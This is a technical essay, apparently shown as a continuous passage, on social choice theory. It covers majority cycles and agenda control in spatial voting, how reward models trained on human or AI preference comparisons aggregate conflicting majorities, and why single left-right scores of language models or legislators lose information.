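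The *uncovered set* contains every policy that can beat any other policy either directly or through one intermediate step. It lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, and in Miller's computer calculations its edge is usually 2r to 2.5r from that centre. The 4r bound doesn't narrow the options for three legislators, because a circle that large contains the whole triangle formed by their preferred policies. For several hundred voters who don't form separate clusters, it restricts the set to a tiny central region.

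*Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986), also by McKelvey, shows that the uncovered set contains the equilibrium outcomes of three different institutions, including two-candidate elections with many voters and cooperative bargaining in small committees. This is a reason to expect real outcomes to fall in the set. If they do, observers may be able to predict roughly where policy will end up without knowing the exact rules. Researchers have estimated the set from legislators' measured positions, as *uncovered set and applications* (2017) describes.

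However, sophisticated voters' protection depends on the setter committing to an agenda. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, with a known final round. In their example, the setter ranks four policies w, x, y and z from best to worst, and z is the status quo. One majority prefers w to x, another x to y, and a third y to z.

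With three rounds, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass even though the voters look ahead. Voters know that in the last round the setter will propose its favourite among the policies that can beat the status quo at that point. Working backwards, they see in the first round that accepting y will eventually lead to w and that rejecting it will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so it accepts y. In the three-voter version of the example, every voter likes w less than the original status quo, z.

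Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds always gets their favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. In the spatial model, this condition almost always holds with three or more issues, but usually doesn't with one or two. A setter may therefore gain by adding a settled issue to a dispute about something else.

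This seriously qualifies the argument from the uncovered set, but the limits that come from the yolk still apply. Each policy must beat the one before it, so with Euclidean voters each round can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre. If the yolk is small and the setter is an extremist, "enough rounds" may be a great many. Ali and colleagues also stress that the deadline is essential, as earlier work had found that a setter has much less power when negotiations can go on indefinitely.

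### Larger majorities and less predictable voters

The 64% rule restores stability without any of these assumptions about agendas, but *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) makes one assumption about individual preferences and another about their distribution. Euclidean preferences satisfy the first because a straight line separates the supporters of any two options. The second requires voters to be spread over a region without gaps, with a density that doesn't form separate clusters. Caplin and Nalebuff's 1991 theorem relaxed this assumption.

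The three legislators violate the second assumption. Two votes out of three is 67%, so every proposal in the agenda above would still pass under the rule. If voters were instead spread evenly over the triangle, any line through its mean would leave at least 4/9 of them on each side, so no rival could win more than 5/9 of the votes, or 56%, against the mean. For an even spread over any convex region with d issues, the limit is 1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ. It is 58% for three issues and rises towards the general limit of about 63% as the number of issues grows.

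Particular electorates often need a much smaller majority. In Miller's legislature of 435, requiring 230 votes (53%) instead of 218 is enough to create unbeaten points. Surprisingly, this is true of the polarised version as well as the one without clusters.

Another reply questions whether voters are as predictable as the theorems assume. In McKelvey's model, a voter who finds one policy closer by a hair's breadth votes for it with certainty. In *probabilistic voting* models, such as the one that the economists Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull published in 1987, a small difference only makes that vote slightly more likely. (Developers use a similar idea when they train models on human comparisons, where cycles can also occur.)

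A simple version shows why this matters. Suppose a voter with ideal point v chooses z over y with probability

1/2 + b(‖v − y‖² − ‖v − z‖²),

where ‖v − y‖ is the distance from v to y, and b is a positive number small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. Adding this up over all n voters gives the expected number of votes for z:

n/2 + b[S(y) − S(z)],

where S is the sum of squared distances to all the voters. Whichever policy has the smaller sum gets more votes on average. Sums are just numbers, so they can't form a cycle, and two parties that want as many votes as possible both move to the point with the smallest sum, which is the mean.

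The five policies in the agenda have S values of 22, 36, 80, 108 and 210. Every step that won by two votes to one under certainty would lose on average here. Voters who respond more strongly to policy have a larger b, and the parties move towards a weighted mean that favours them.

This stability depends on voters being quite unpredictable. For one formula to cover every vote in the agenda, b must be below about 0.005, so the legislator who wants no change would have at most a 50.3% chance of choosing (−2.8, 2.9) over (2.9, 2.9). If voters nearly always choose the closer policy, the model approaches ordinary majority voting, and the cycles can return.

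## Does the same instability arise when a model is trained on majority preferences?

A legislature without a stable centre can keep replacing one policy with another, but training a language model on people's preferences ends with a single set of scores. If the preferences contain a majority cycle, the scores must contradict at least one majority, and the training method determines which.

### From comparisons to a reward model

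A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every response a number called its reward. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

Most developers fit the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers response y to response z with probability

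1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. This is the same as minimising the sum of log(1 + e^x) over all comparisons, where x is the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the preferred one. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response trails by 2.

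Written principles can replace raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a principle such as "be harmless". *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter, so the same theory covers both raters and principles.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement among raters as random error in judging the same quality. But raters who disagree about a text on immigration may want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one reward to such raters' choices combines their preferences, much as a voting rule does.

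### Majorities that no reward can match

Suppose the three legislators from the earlier examples rate three texts, one arguing for no new spending (0,0), one for defence spending only (2,0), and one for spending on both defence and education (2,2). These budgets form the majority cycle described earlier, in which "both" beats "none", "none" beats "defence", and "defence" beats "both". No set of rewards can match all three majorities, because "both" would need a higher reward than "none", "none" a higher reward than "defence", and "defence" a higher reward than "both".

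In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, some assignment of rewards agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

They also calculate how likely cycles are. For three responses, they choose at random what share of raters holds each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the results contain a cycle. If at least three raters each draw a ranking at random, the probability of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

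A Condorcet winner can exist even when some responses form a cycle, because a response outside the cycle may beat every other response. But in this model, Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about ten times less likely.

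These probabilities describe randomly generated rankings, but real raters' opinions have more structure. If an odd number of raters all had single-peaked preferences on the same left-right line, Black's theorem would rule out cycles no matter how many texts they compared. How often cycles occur in political feedback therefore depends partly on how well one line describes the raters' opinions.

Liu and colleagues assume that each rater is consistent, but a language model acting as the rater may not be. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when forced to choose between pairs. It proposes that such a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. If so, a single judge applying a written principle can produce a cycle before anyone combines its judgments with those of other judges.

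### Reward training always gives an answer

One reply is that Bradley–Terry training isn't designed to match every majority. Given enough comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any number, it ranks responses by their *Borda score*. This is the share of raters who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives in the data. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule for elections in the eighteenth century.

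Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the optimum, the average win rate that the rewards predict for each response equals its actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the responses by their actual win rates, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle.

In the budget example, each text beats one rival with two thirds of the votes and loses to the other with one third, so all three have a Borda score of 50% and receive the same reward. Three raters with no preference who tossed coins would, on average, produce the same rewards. Someone who saw only the rewards couldn't tell an indifferent population from one in which, whichever text is chosen, two thirds prefer another.

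The Borda ranking can also fail to put a Condorcet winner first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. The rewards in this table come from solving the Bradley–Terry conditions for the example, with B's reward set to zero.

| Response | Majority contests won | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
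| A | 1 | 70% | 1.55 |
| B | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| C | 2 | 60% | 1.24 |

C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but A gets the highest reward because all five raters prefer it to B. The rewards imply that 58% of raters prefer A to C, but only 40% do.

Further training can magnify this small error. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, ideal training would multiply each response's earlier probability by e^(βr), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, where β measures how heavily training weights reward. If A and C were equally likely before training and β is 10, the model will produce A about 21 times as often as C.

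One argument for A is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five raters rank C last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and note the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers. An evaluator may well want a political chatbot to give broadly acceptable answers, but this is a judgement about what neutrality should mean, and anyone who uses the reward model adopts it without having to state it.

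The ranking also depends on which responses the raters compare. Suppose the developer adds a second text arguing for defence spending only, with slightly different wording. "None" now beats two of the other texts and loses to one, so its score rises to 56%. The two defence texts stay at 50%, and "both" falls to 44%. Duplicating "both" instead would put "defence" first, and duplicating "none" would put "both" first. Whoever selects the texts can therefore decide which budget wins without changing anyone's preferences, somewhat as an agenda setter can. Halpern and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry training is generally sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers. Giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours reduces the problem, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as close.

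Some developers train on the majority's choice for each pair instead of the raters' individual choices. Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many pairwise majority votes each response wins. This puts C first in the five-rater example, but the three budget texts still tie, with one win each.

### Voters as directions

So far, each response could receive any reward. In practice, a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it works from their features. An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, or a point in a space where similar texts tend to be close together. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use this space for what they call linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

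Each voter i is a direction vᵢ in the embedding space. The voter scores a response x by the inner product ⟨vᵢ, x⟩, which measures how far x lies along that direction. The voter therefore prefers response b to response a if ⟨vᵢ, b − a⟩ is positive. The reward model must have the same form, but with a single direction θ for all voters.

These voters have no ideal point, because they always want to go further in their own direction. A Euclidean voter whose ideal point is very far away behaves nearly the same way.

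Hollender and Kraiczy call a reward direction θ *pairwise majority consistent* if ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive for every change x that a strict majority of voters likes. Such a direction need not exist. Suppose three voters point in directions v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 120 degrees from the others. The second and third voters both like a move directly away from v₁, so ⟨θ, v₁⟩ must be negative if θ is majority consistent. For the same reason, ⟨θ, v₂⟩ and ⟨θ, v₃⟩ must be negative, and so must the sum of all three. But v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, so the sum must be zero, and no θ can be majority consistent for these voters.

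The condition closely resembles a median in all directions, which the spatial model requires for a stable centre. This parallel is an inference from the two definitions, not a theorem of Hollender and Kraiczy. Suppose there is at least one change that all voters like. We can then place a flat screen across the direction of that change so that every voter's arrow, when extended, hits it. Any other change divides the screen with a straight line (or a hyperplane, in higher dimensions), with the voters who like the change on one side. The reward's arrow also hits the screen, and it can land on the majority's side of every such line only if it lands on a median in all directions of the voters' points.

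The screen has one dimension fewer than the embedding. With two features, the screen is a line, so an odd number of voters always has a median and a majority-consistent reward exists. With three features, the screen is a plane, and in the usual case of an odd number of voters at different points, a majority-consistent reward requires Plott's opposite pairs. If the arrows hit the screen where the five voters stood in the earlier example of opposite pairs, a reward pointing at (0,0) is majority consistent. If the fourth voter then moves sideways, no reward direction is. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so three or more voters with different views would be very unlikely to balance in the way required.

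This standard is demanding because it covers every possible change to a response. Ge and colleagues' version covers only a fixed list of responses, and a reward may well match every majority preference on a short list.

Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. If one principle has 51% of the weight and another has 49%, a majority-consistent reward must follow the first and ignore the second. A small change in the weights would reverse this. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two.

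### When all voters agree

A reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference is harder to excuse. *Pareto optimality* requires that if all voters prefer b to a, b gets the higher reward. Bradley–Terry training satisfies this when each response can receive any reward. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward must be linear, Bradley–Terry training can violate Pareto optimality, and so can training with any other loss from a broad class of convex functions. (Their proof contains a wrong value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected.) Every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair also violates Pareto optimality for some set of voters.

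Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-voter example. Suppose the voter's direction is (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's scores are 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.005 for c, so the voter slightly prefers c to b. The reward direction is limited to length 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far from the others along the first feature, so the loss is smallest when the reward direction points almost exactly along that feature. The reward for c is then about −0.01, which ranks it below b.

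With several voters, no one has to impose a limit on length. When two voters disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward increases the loss whichever option it favors, so disagreement keeps the rewards small. Within that limit, training favors the comparisons that affect the loss most, and it may get a unanimous but minor one wrong.

More flexible rewards don't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, even with two features and three voters. Their counterexample for degree 2 uses eight responses, and the one for degree 10 uses 112. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the network's parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that the same is true of larger networks, including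 those that developers use. These theorems show that failures are possible, but not how common they are.

Changing the comparison data can help. Linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality when the comparisons cover all directions in the embedding space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart, provided at least two voters point in different directions. Pareto optimality can fail if the distances vary, even when the directions are covered evenly. Majority consistency can fail even when both conditions on the data hold.

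For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can work out what this ideal training does. If a voter likes a change x, and s = ⟨θ, x⟩ is the reward for it, the loss is

log(1 + e^−s) = log(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)) − s/2.

The first term is the same for s and −s, so with evenly spread data its total depends only on the length of θ. If every vᵢ has length 1, the second term adds up to a negative constant times ⟨θ, vᵢ⟩ for each voter i. For any given length of θ, the loss is therefore smallest when θ points along v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, which is the direction of the voters' mean.

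The mean agrees with every unanimous preference but can contradict a majority, just as the mean position on a line can lose to the median. The parties also ended up at the mean in the simple model of probabilistic voting. For the three voters 120 degrees apart, their vectors sum to zero, so training gives every response the same reward.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward contradicts real raters. They used rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. After the researchers removed some preferences to break any cycles, a linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry method on 500 of these groups reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Another method, designed to avoid such reversals, produced a linear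 reward that reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively. In this dataset, most of the conflict with majorities therefore came from the training method rather than the restriction to linear rewards. These percentages come from the comparisons used for training, so they don't show how well either reward would predict majorities on new statements.

### Training without a single score

*Nash learning from human feedback* proposes training a model to predict what share of raters would prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a single score. The developer then trains two language models against each other, each to produce responses that raters prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its behaviour.

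For a single prompt, and without a penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, the equilibrium is a *maximal lottery*, an older voting rule that picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the model always gives the same response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it chooses at random among at least three responses.

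In the five-rater example, a model trained this way produces C every time. In the budget example, it produces each of the three texts a third of the time. No fixed response beats this mixture on average, so the mixture is stable, even though two thirds of the raters would prefer another text to whichever one the model produces.

Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for raters' average satisfaction among methods that see one comparison per rater, provided that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and their choices closely track their satisfaction. Liu and colleagues emphasise that mixing also preserves minority views, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of raters prefer one response to every alternative, the model gives that response every time, and its output doesn't reflect the views of the other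 49%.

Mixing also makes a model's position harder to measure. An evaluator who asks the budget question once will place the model at (0,0), (2,0) or (2,2), depending on chance. An evaluator who asks many times and averages the answers will place it at about (1.33, 0.67), a budget the model never recommends.

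## What does a single axis keep, and what does it lose?

An evaluator may measure a language model's stance on a hundred issues and then publish one left-right score. This is a *projection*, which replaces a point in many dimensions with its coordinates on one or a few axes. Differences between positions that the axes don't record are called *off-axis variation*.

A projection onto a single axis can be faithful enough for some uses and not for others. If readers want to know which of two policies each voter prefers, the preferred policy must always be the nearer one on the axis. If they only want to know what a majority prefers, mistakes about individual voters are acceptable as long as they cancel out. An overseer who reads "centre-left" and infers a stance on prison sentences needs the score to predict positions on issues that were not used to calculate it. An overseer who compares this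 year's model with last year's needs a score that would barely change if the evaluator had picked other questions of the same kind.

### Who prefers what

Suppose a voter's ideal point is (0,0) and the options are (2,0) and (1,5). The voter prefers (2,0), which is 2 units away, to (1,5), which is about 5.1 units away. A chart that shows only the first issue puts the options at distances of 2 and 1, so the voter appears to prefer (1,5).

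Squared distance from an ideal point at (0,0) is the sum of a part along the axis and a part off it. These parts are 4 and 0 for the option at (2,0), and 1 and 25 for the option at (1,5). On the axis alone, (1,5) is closer by 3, but the off-axis part makes it farther away overall, by 22. Projecting onto the axis reverses a preference whenever the off-axis difference favours the option that looks worse on the axis and is larger than the difference along the axis. Projection is therefore fairly safe for comparing options that differ mainly along the axis.

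Instead of using a projection, a researcher can place voters and options anywhere on a line, as long as each voter is nearer to the options they like more. Even this is sometimes impossible with only two voters and four options. Suppose a left-wing voter ranks a left-wing bill first and a right-wing bill last, and a right-wing voter does the opposite. Both rank two compromise bills in between, and both prefer the first compromise because the second is badly drafted. On a line, a voter's least favourite option is always at one end, so the left-wing and right-wing bills must be at the two ends, with the compromises between them. The left-wing voter must then prefer the compromise nearer the left-wing bill, and the right-wing voter the one nearer the right-wing bill, so they can't both prefer the same one.

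*Euclidean preferences* (Bogomolnaia and Laslier, 2004) shows how many dimensions are enough for any set of voters. A *profile* lists every voter's ranking of the options. With I voters and A options, every profile fits in d dimensions if and only if d is at least the smaller of I and A − 1. Three options therefore never need more than two dimensions, however many voters there are. Fifteen parties ranking ten policies can need up to nine, depending on their rankings.

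Either number is enough. If there are few options, we can place them all equally far from one another, like the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron, and every possible ranking will then match the distances from some point where we can put a voter. If there are few voters, we can give each one their own axis, arrange the options along it in that voter's order, and put the voter far beyond their favourite. From so far away, distance depends almost entirely on the voter's own axis, so the options they prefer are closer to them.

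The exact formula allows voters to be indifferent between options. If every ranking is strict, the number of dimensions needed lies between min(I − 1, A − 1) and min(I, A − 1), and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists closing this gap as an open problem. With three voters, the number can be either two or three, depending on how many options there are. Two dimensions are always enough for seven options. Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, used a computer search to find a placement in the plane for each of the 12,693,241 profiles they needed to check. With eight options, some profiles need a third dimension.

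Some of the profiles that need the most dimensions are larger versions of the majority cycle. The first voter ranks k options, and each later voter takes the previous voter's ranking and moves its first option to the end. With k voters, such a profile needs k − 1 dimensions. The three legislators' rankings of the budgets "none", "defence" and "both" are the smallest case, k = 3, so they fit in a plane but not on a line.

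Measuring distance differently doesn't help a single axis, because straight-line (Euclidean) and city-block distance are the same on a line. In more dimensions it makes some difference. Chen, Nöllenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Multidimensional Manhattan Preferences*, found that min(I, A − 1) dimensions are also enough for city-block distance. In the plane, city-block distance can represent any profile of four voters and four options, which Euclidean distance can't, but it can fail with three voters and six options. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, extended the min(I, A − 1) guarantee to all p-norms, a family of distance measures that includes both.

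### How common and how large are the errors?

A guarantee for every profile has to cover unusual ones, so it may overstate the problem. Counting the rankings that a low-dimensional space can hold is another way to see how much it leaves out. With ten options on a line, a voter's ranking changes only when the voter crosses the midpoint between two options. Ten options form 45 pairs, so at most 45 midpoints divide the line into at most 46 intervals, and all the voters together can have at most 46 different rankings. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the corresponding limits in more dimensions.

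| Dimensions | Most rankings of ten options that can fit at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 916 |
| 3 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 342,964 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 (all of them) |

Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2023), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, found that almost no profile of random rankings has an exact fit when the number of dimensions is small compared with the numbers of voters and options. This is because a large random electorate is very likely to contain one of the cyclic patterns described above, and a single such pattern rules out an exact fit.

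They then put a lower limit on the error. They assume the best possible Euclidean model of some existing voters, draw one more ranking at random, and find the closest ranking that the model can represent. The error is the share of pairs of options that are in opposite orders in these two rankings. In some cases it averages at least 7%.

The 7% figure is a lower limit, and Thorburn and colleagues stress that the real error may be substantially larger. For comparison, ranking the options at random would get half the pairs wrong. The limit applies only if the existing voters have at least as many different rankings as the space can hold. Assuming random rankings, however, tends to overstate the error, because political opinions have structure, and an axis is useful to the extent that they do.

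Real rankings rarely fit a spatial model exactly. Dvořák and colleagues report that at least 91.5% of the elections in PrefLib, a library of real preference data, don't fit in two dimensions, and *Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013) strongly rejects the spatial model for three US national elections. But exact fit is a strict test, because one voter with an unusual ranking can make an election with thousands of voters fail it. For oversight, how many preferences an axis gets wrong, and which ones, matters more than whether the fit is exact.

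### Finding the best line

If an exact line exists, a computer can find it quickly. *Recognizing One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (Knoblauch, 2008) gives a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of options. For two or more dimensions, *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Peters, 2016) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

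Researchers usually settle for an approximate axis. A popular choice is the first *principal component*, the axis along which the data vary most, but it can miss a line that fits the data exactly. In Knoblauch's example, one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Both rankings fit on a line with the options in the order a, b, c. The first principal component, however, puts b and c at the same point, because both people prefer b to c and the method uses only preferences that vary between people.

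The same thing can happen when researchers compare language models. If every model takes the left-wing side on immigration, immigration has no effect on the principal component. The models may be spread evenly around zero even though they all lean left on that issue. An axis calculated from the models alone can show how they differ, but it can't show a lean they share.

### What a majority prefers

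If an axis is right about every voter, it is also right about every majority, but errors about a few voters can make it wrong about most majorities. Suppose an evaluator places the three legislators and the three budgets on an axis of total spending. The legislators want totals of 0, 4 and 4, and the budgets "none", "defence" and "both" have totals of 0, 2 and 4.

| Comparison | Majority with both issues | Majority on total spending |
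|---|---|---|
| "Both" or "none" | "Both" | "Both" |
| "None" or "defence" | "None" | "Defence" |
| "Defence" or "both" | "Defence" | "Both" |

Three legislators each compare three pairs of budgets, and the axis gets seven of these nine preferences right. The two it gets wrong are the defence legislator's preference for "defence" over "both" and the education legislator's preference for "none" over "defence". Each of these votes decides a majority, so the axis gets only one of the three majorities right.

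An axis can also predict every majority vote correctly while misplacing the voters. In the earlier example of five voters on a line, at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, the majority always prefers whichever option is closer to 4. A chart that put all five voters at 4 would predict every majority vote correctly but hide all their disagreements.

The three budget majorities form a cycle, which can't happen on a line, so no line could have reproduced all three. Because a one-dimensional chart shows a consistent majority ranking whether or not one exists, an evaluator can't use it as evidence that the public has a stable centre.

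Some shapes other than a line preserve part of the majority's ranking. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* suggests a tree for cases where the extremes are hard to order. For example, it may be unclear whether a party focused on the environment is further left than one focused on women's rights, so each can have its own branch. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the branches, there is still a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote. But on any tree that isn't a line, the options below the winner can form a cycle, which leaves the majority with no consistent ranking of them.

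### Many positions with the same score

Suppose an evaluator codes a model's stance on each of 20 issues as −1 for left or +1 for right, and adds up the numbers. A score of zero means the model took ten left-wing stances and ten right-wing ones. It could do this in 184,756 different ways, which is about 18% of all possible patterns of stances.

Two of these models can disagree on every issue. One might take the left-wing side on the first ten issues and the right-wing side on the rest, while the other does the reverse. Both appear at the centre of the chart, but in the full issue space they are as far apart as a model that is left-wing on every issue and one that is right-wing on every issue.

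If the models can also take no side, coded as 0, the number of patterns with a score of zero rises to about 377 million. In one of these patterns, the model takes no side on anything. Many people would call only that model neutral, but a model with any of the others gets the same score.

How much the score reveals depends on how strongly stances on different issues are correlated. If the correlations are strong, most of these patterns may never occur. In the extreme case where a model's stance on one issue determines all the others, the only possible scores are −20 and +20, and each corresponds to a single pattern.

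### A reliable score can describe very little

Suppose the correlation between any two of the 20 issues is 0.2, and that stances on each issue vary equally across the models or people in the data. We can set the variance of each issue (the average squared distance from its mean) to 1, so that the total is 20. In this case the first principal component gives every issue the same weight, so it ranks everyone in the same order as the summed score. Its variance is

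1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8,

which is 24% of the total. The other 76% is off-axis variation.

*Reliability* measures how closely the score would match one from different questions, as the correlation between scores from two separate sets of 20 issues of the same kind. The variance of each summed score is 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2 = 96. The covariance between the two scores is 20 × 20 × 0.2 = 80, because each of the 20 issues in one set has a covariance of 0.2 with each of the 20 in the other. The reliability is 80/96, or 0.83.

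A reliability of 0.83 looks reassuring, and for some purposes it is. An evaluator who replaced all 20 questions would put the models in much the same order. But the score accounts for only about 17% of the variance on an issue outside the set, so it says little about any particular stance. Asking more questions barely changes this:

| Number of issues | Share of variance on the axis | Reliability | Share of variance explained on a new issue |
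|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 0.56 | 11% |
| 20 | 24% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 100 | 21% | 0.96 | 19% |

As the number of issues grows, reliability approaches 1, while the share of variance the axis explains falls towards 20%. Averaging over many issues removes chance differences between questionnaires, but it doesn't make the issues more strongly related. A developer could truthfully report a reliability of 0.96 for a score that accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its models' stances.

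A simple example shows what such numbers mean for guessing a stance. Suppose a population has two equally large camps, left and right, and everyone takes their own camp's side on each issue with the same probability, independently of their other stances. If that probability is 72%, the correlation between issues is about 0.2. Even someone who knew a person's camp would guess a new stance correctly only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. About 2% of people would score zero on 20 issues, with ten left stances and ten right. All 184,756 patterns that give this score would be equally common, so the score would not help in guessing these people's stances on any one of the issues.

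A single axis can explain a small share of the variance even when no second axis is missing. In this example, each of the other 19 principal components holds 4% of the variance, so adding one to the chart would hardly improve it. The division into camps is the only pattern shared across issues, and the rest of the variation is specific to single issues. An overseer who needs to know about one of those issues has to measure it directly.

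### Choosing the axis is a form of slant

The reliability of 0.83 holds only if the replacement questions come from the same pool. With a different pool, even the sign of the score can change. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on every economic question and the right-wing side on every social one. It scores −10 on a questionnaire with 15 economic questions and 5 social ones, +10 if those numbers are swapped, and zero with ten of each. All three scores are correct sums of the model's stances, and each questionnaire could be highly reliable for questions drawn from its own pool.

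Economists have studied the same choice in news reporting. *A Spatial Theory of Media Slant and Voter Choice* (Duggan and Martinelli, 2011) treats media slant as a systematic filter that reduces many political dimensions to the one voters see, rather than as the omission of inconvenient facts. On this account, an outlet can be slanted without reporting anything false, because somebody has to choose how to combine the dimensions into one.

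They worked out the details in an earlier paper, *The Role of Media Slant in Elections and Economics* (2008). An incumbent with low taxes and low public spending, at (0,0), faces a challenger whose spending and tax policies each lie somewhere between 0 and 1. Voters don't know the challenger's policies and consider every combination equally likely. A news outlet reports one number, which amounts to

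spending − σ × tax,

where σ is the slant. If σ is 0, the outlet covers only spending. As σ grows, tax dominates the report, and in the extreme case the outlet covers nothing else. An outlet with σ = 1 is "balanced", because it gives both issues equal weight. Voters know the slant and take it into account.

Balanced coverage still loses a lot of information. The report is zero for a challenger at (0.2, 0.2), who wants slightly more spending and tax than the incumbent, and for a challenger at (0.9, 0.9), who wants far more of both. It would also be zero for the incumbent's own policies.

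The slant can decide the election. The net benefit of public spending g to voters is 2bg − 3g², where b measures how much they value it. If b is 0.9, they gain from any level of spending up to 0.6 and lose from anything higher. They would therefore like to elect the challenger at (0.2, 0.2) and reject the one at (0.9, 0.9). (Taxes don't affect their vote directly, because the government returns the revenue.)

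If the outlet covers only spending, voters elect the challenger whenever spending is below 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. If it covers only tax, voters learn nothing about spending. On average, a challenger's spending would leave them slightly worse off, so they always keep the incumbent. Balanced coverage gives the challenger a 40.5% chance of winning. The outlet never lies, and only its choice of what to cover differs between the three cases.

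Balance isn't always best for voters either. In the model, they also choose between a well-paid job that requires costly education and a worse-paid one that doesn't, and they take the worse-paid job if they expect high taxes. Duggan and Martinelli find that when b is below 1 and education is fairly cheap compared with the extra pay, balanced coverage leaves voters worse off than coverage slanted towards either candidate. This is because balanced reports sometimes lead voters to elect the challenger while expecting high taxes, so they take the worse-paid jobs. The result depends on the model's assumptions about work and taxes, but it shows that giving every issue the same weight doesn't guarantee the most useful summary.

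These voters know exactly how the outlet weighs the two issues, so they can work out which policies are consistent with its report. Many readers of a political chart of language models can't do this for a dot near the centre, because they don't see the questions or their weights.

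## Do the politics of legislators and citizens fit on one axis?

In the US Congress, a legislator's position on a single left–right axis predicts about nine in ten of their votes. Political scientists often cite this as evidence that politics is close to one-dimensional. Statistical methods estimate these positions from *roll-call votes*, which record how each legislator voted. Citizens' survey answers fit a single axis much less well.

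### From votes to positions

Scaling methods start from legislators' votes and use the spatial model to look for the ideal points that would make those votes most likely. Legislators don't always vote for the nearer option, so the methods give each of them a probability of voting yes.

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, NOMINATE. Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, describe a version in which a legislator's satisfaction with the outcome of a yes vote is

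u(yes) = β exp[−½(w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + …)],

where d₁ is the distance from the ideal point to that outcome on the first axis, w₁ is the weight of that axis, and β measures how much distance matters compared with chance. The same formula gives u(no), and the probability of a yes vote is

e^u(yes) / (e^u(yes) + e^u(no)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with satisfaction in place of reward. Suppose there is one axis and β and w have the software's starting values, 15 and 0.5. If a yes vote leads to a policy at 0.6 and a no vote to one at −0.4, a legislator at 0.5 has an 81% chance of voting yes. A legislator at 0.1, midway between the two policies, is equally likely to vote either way.

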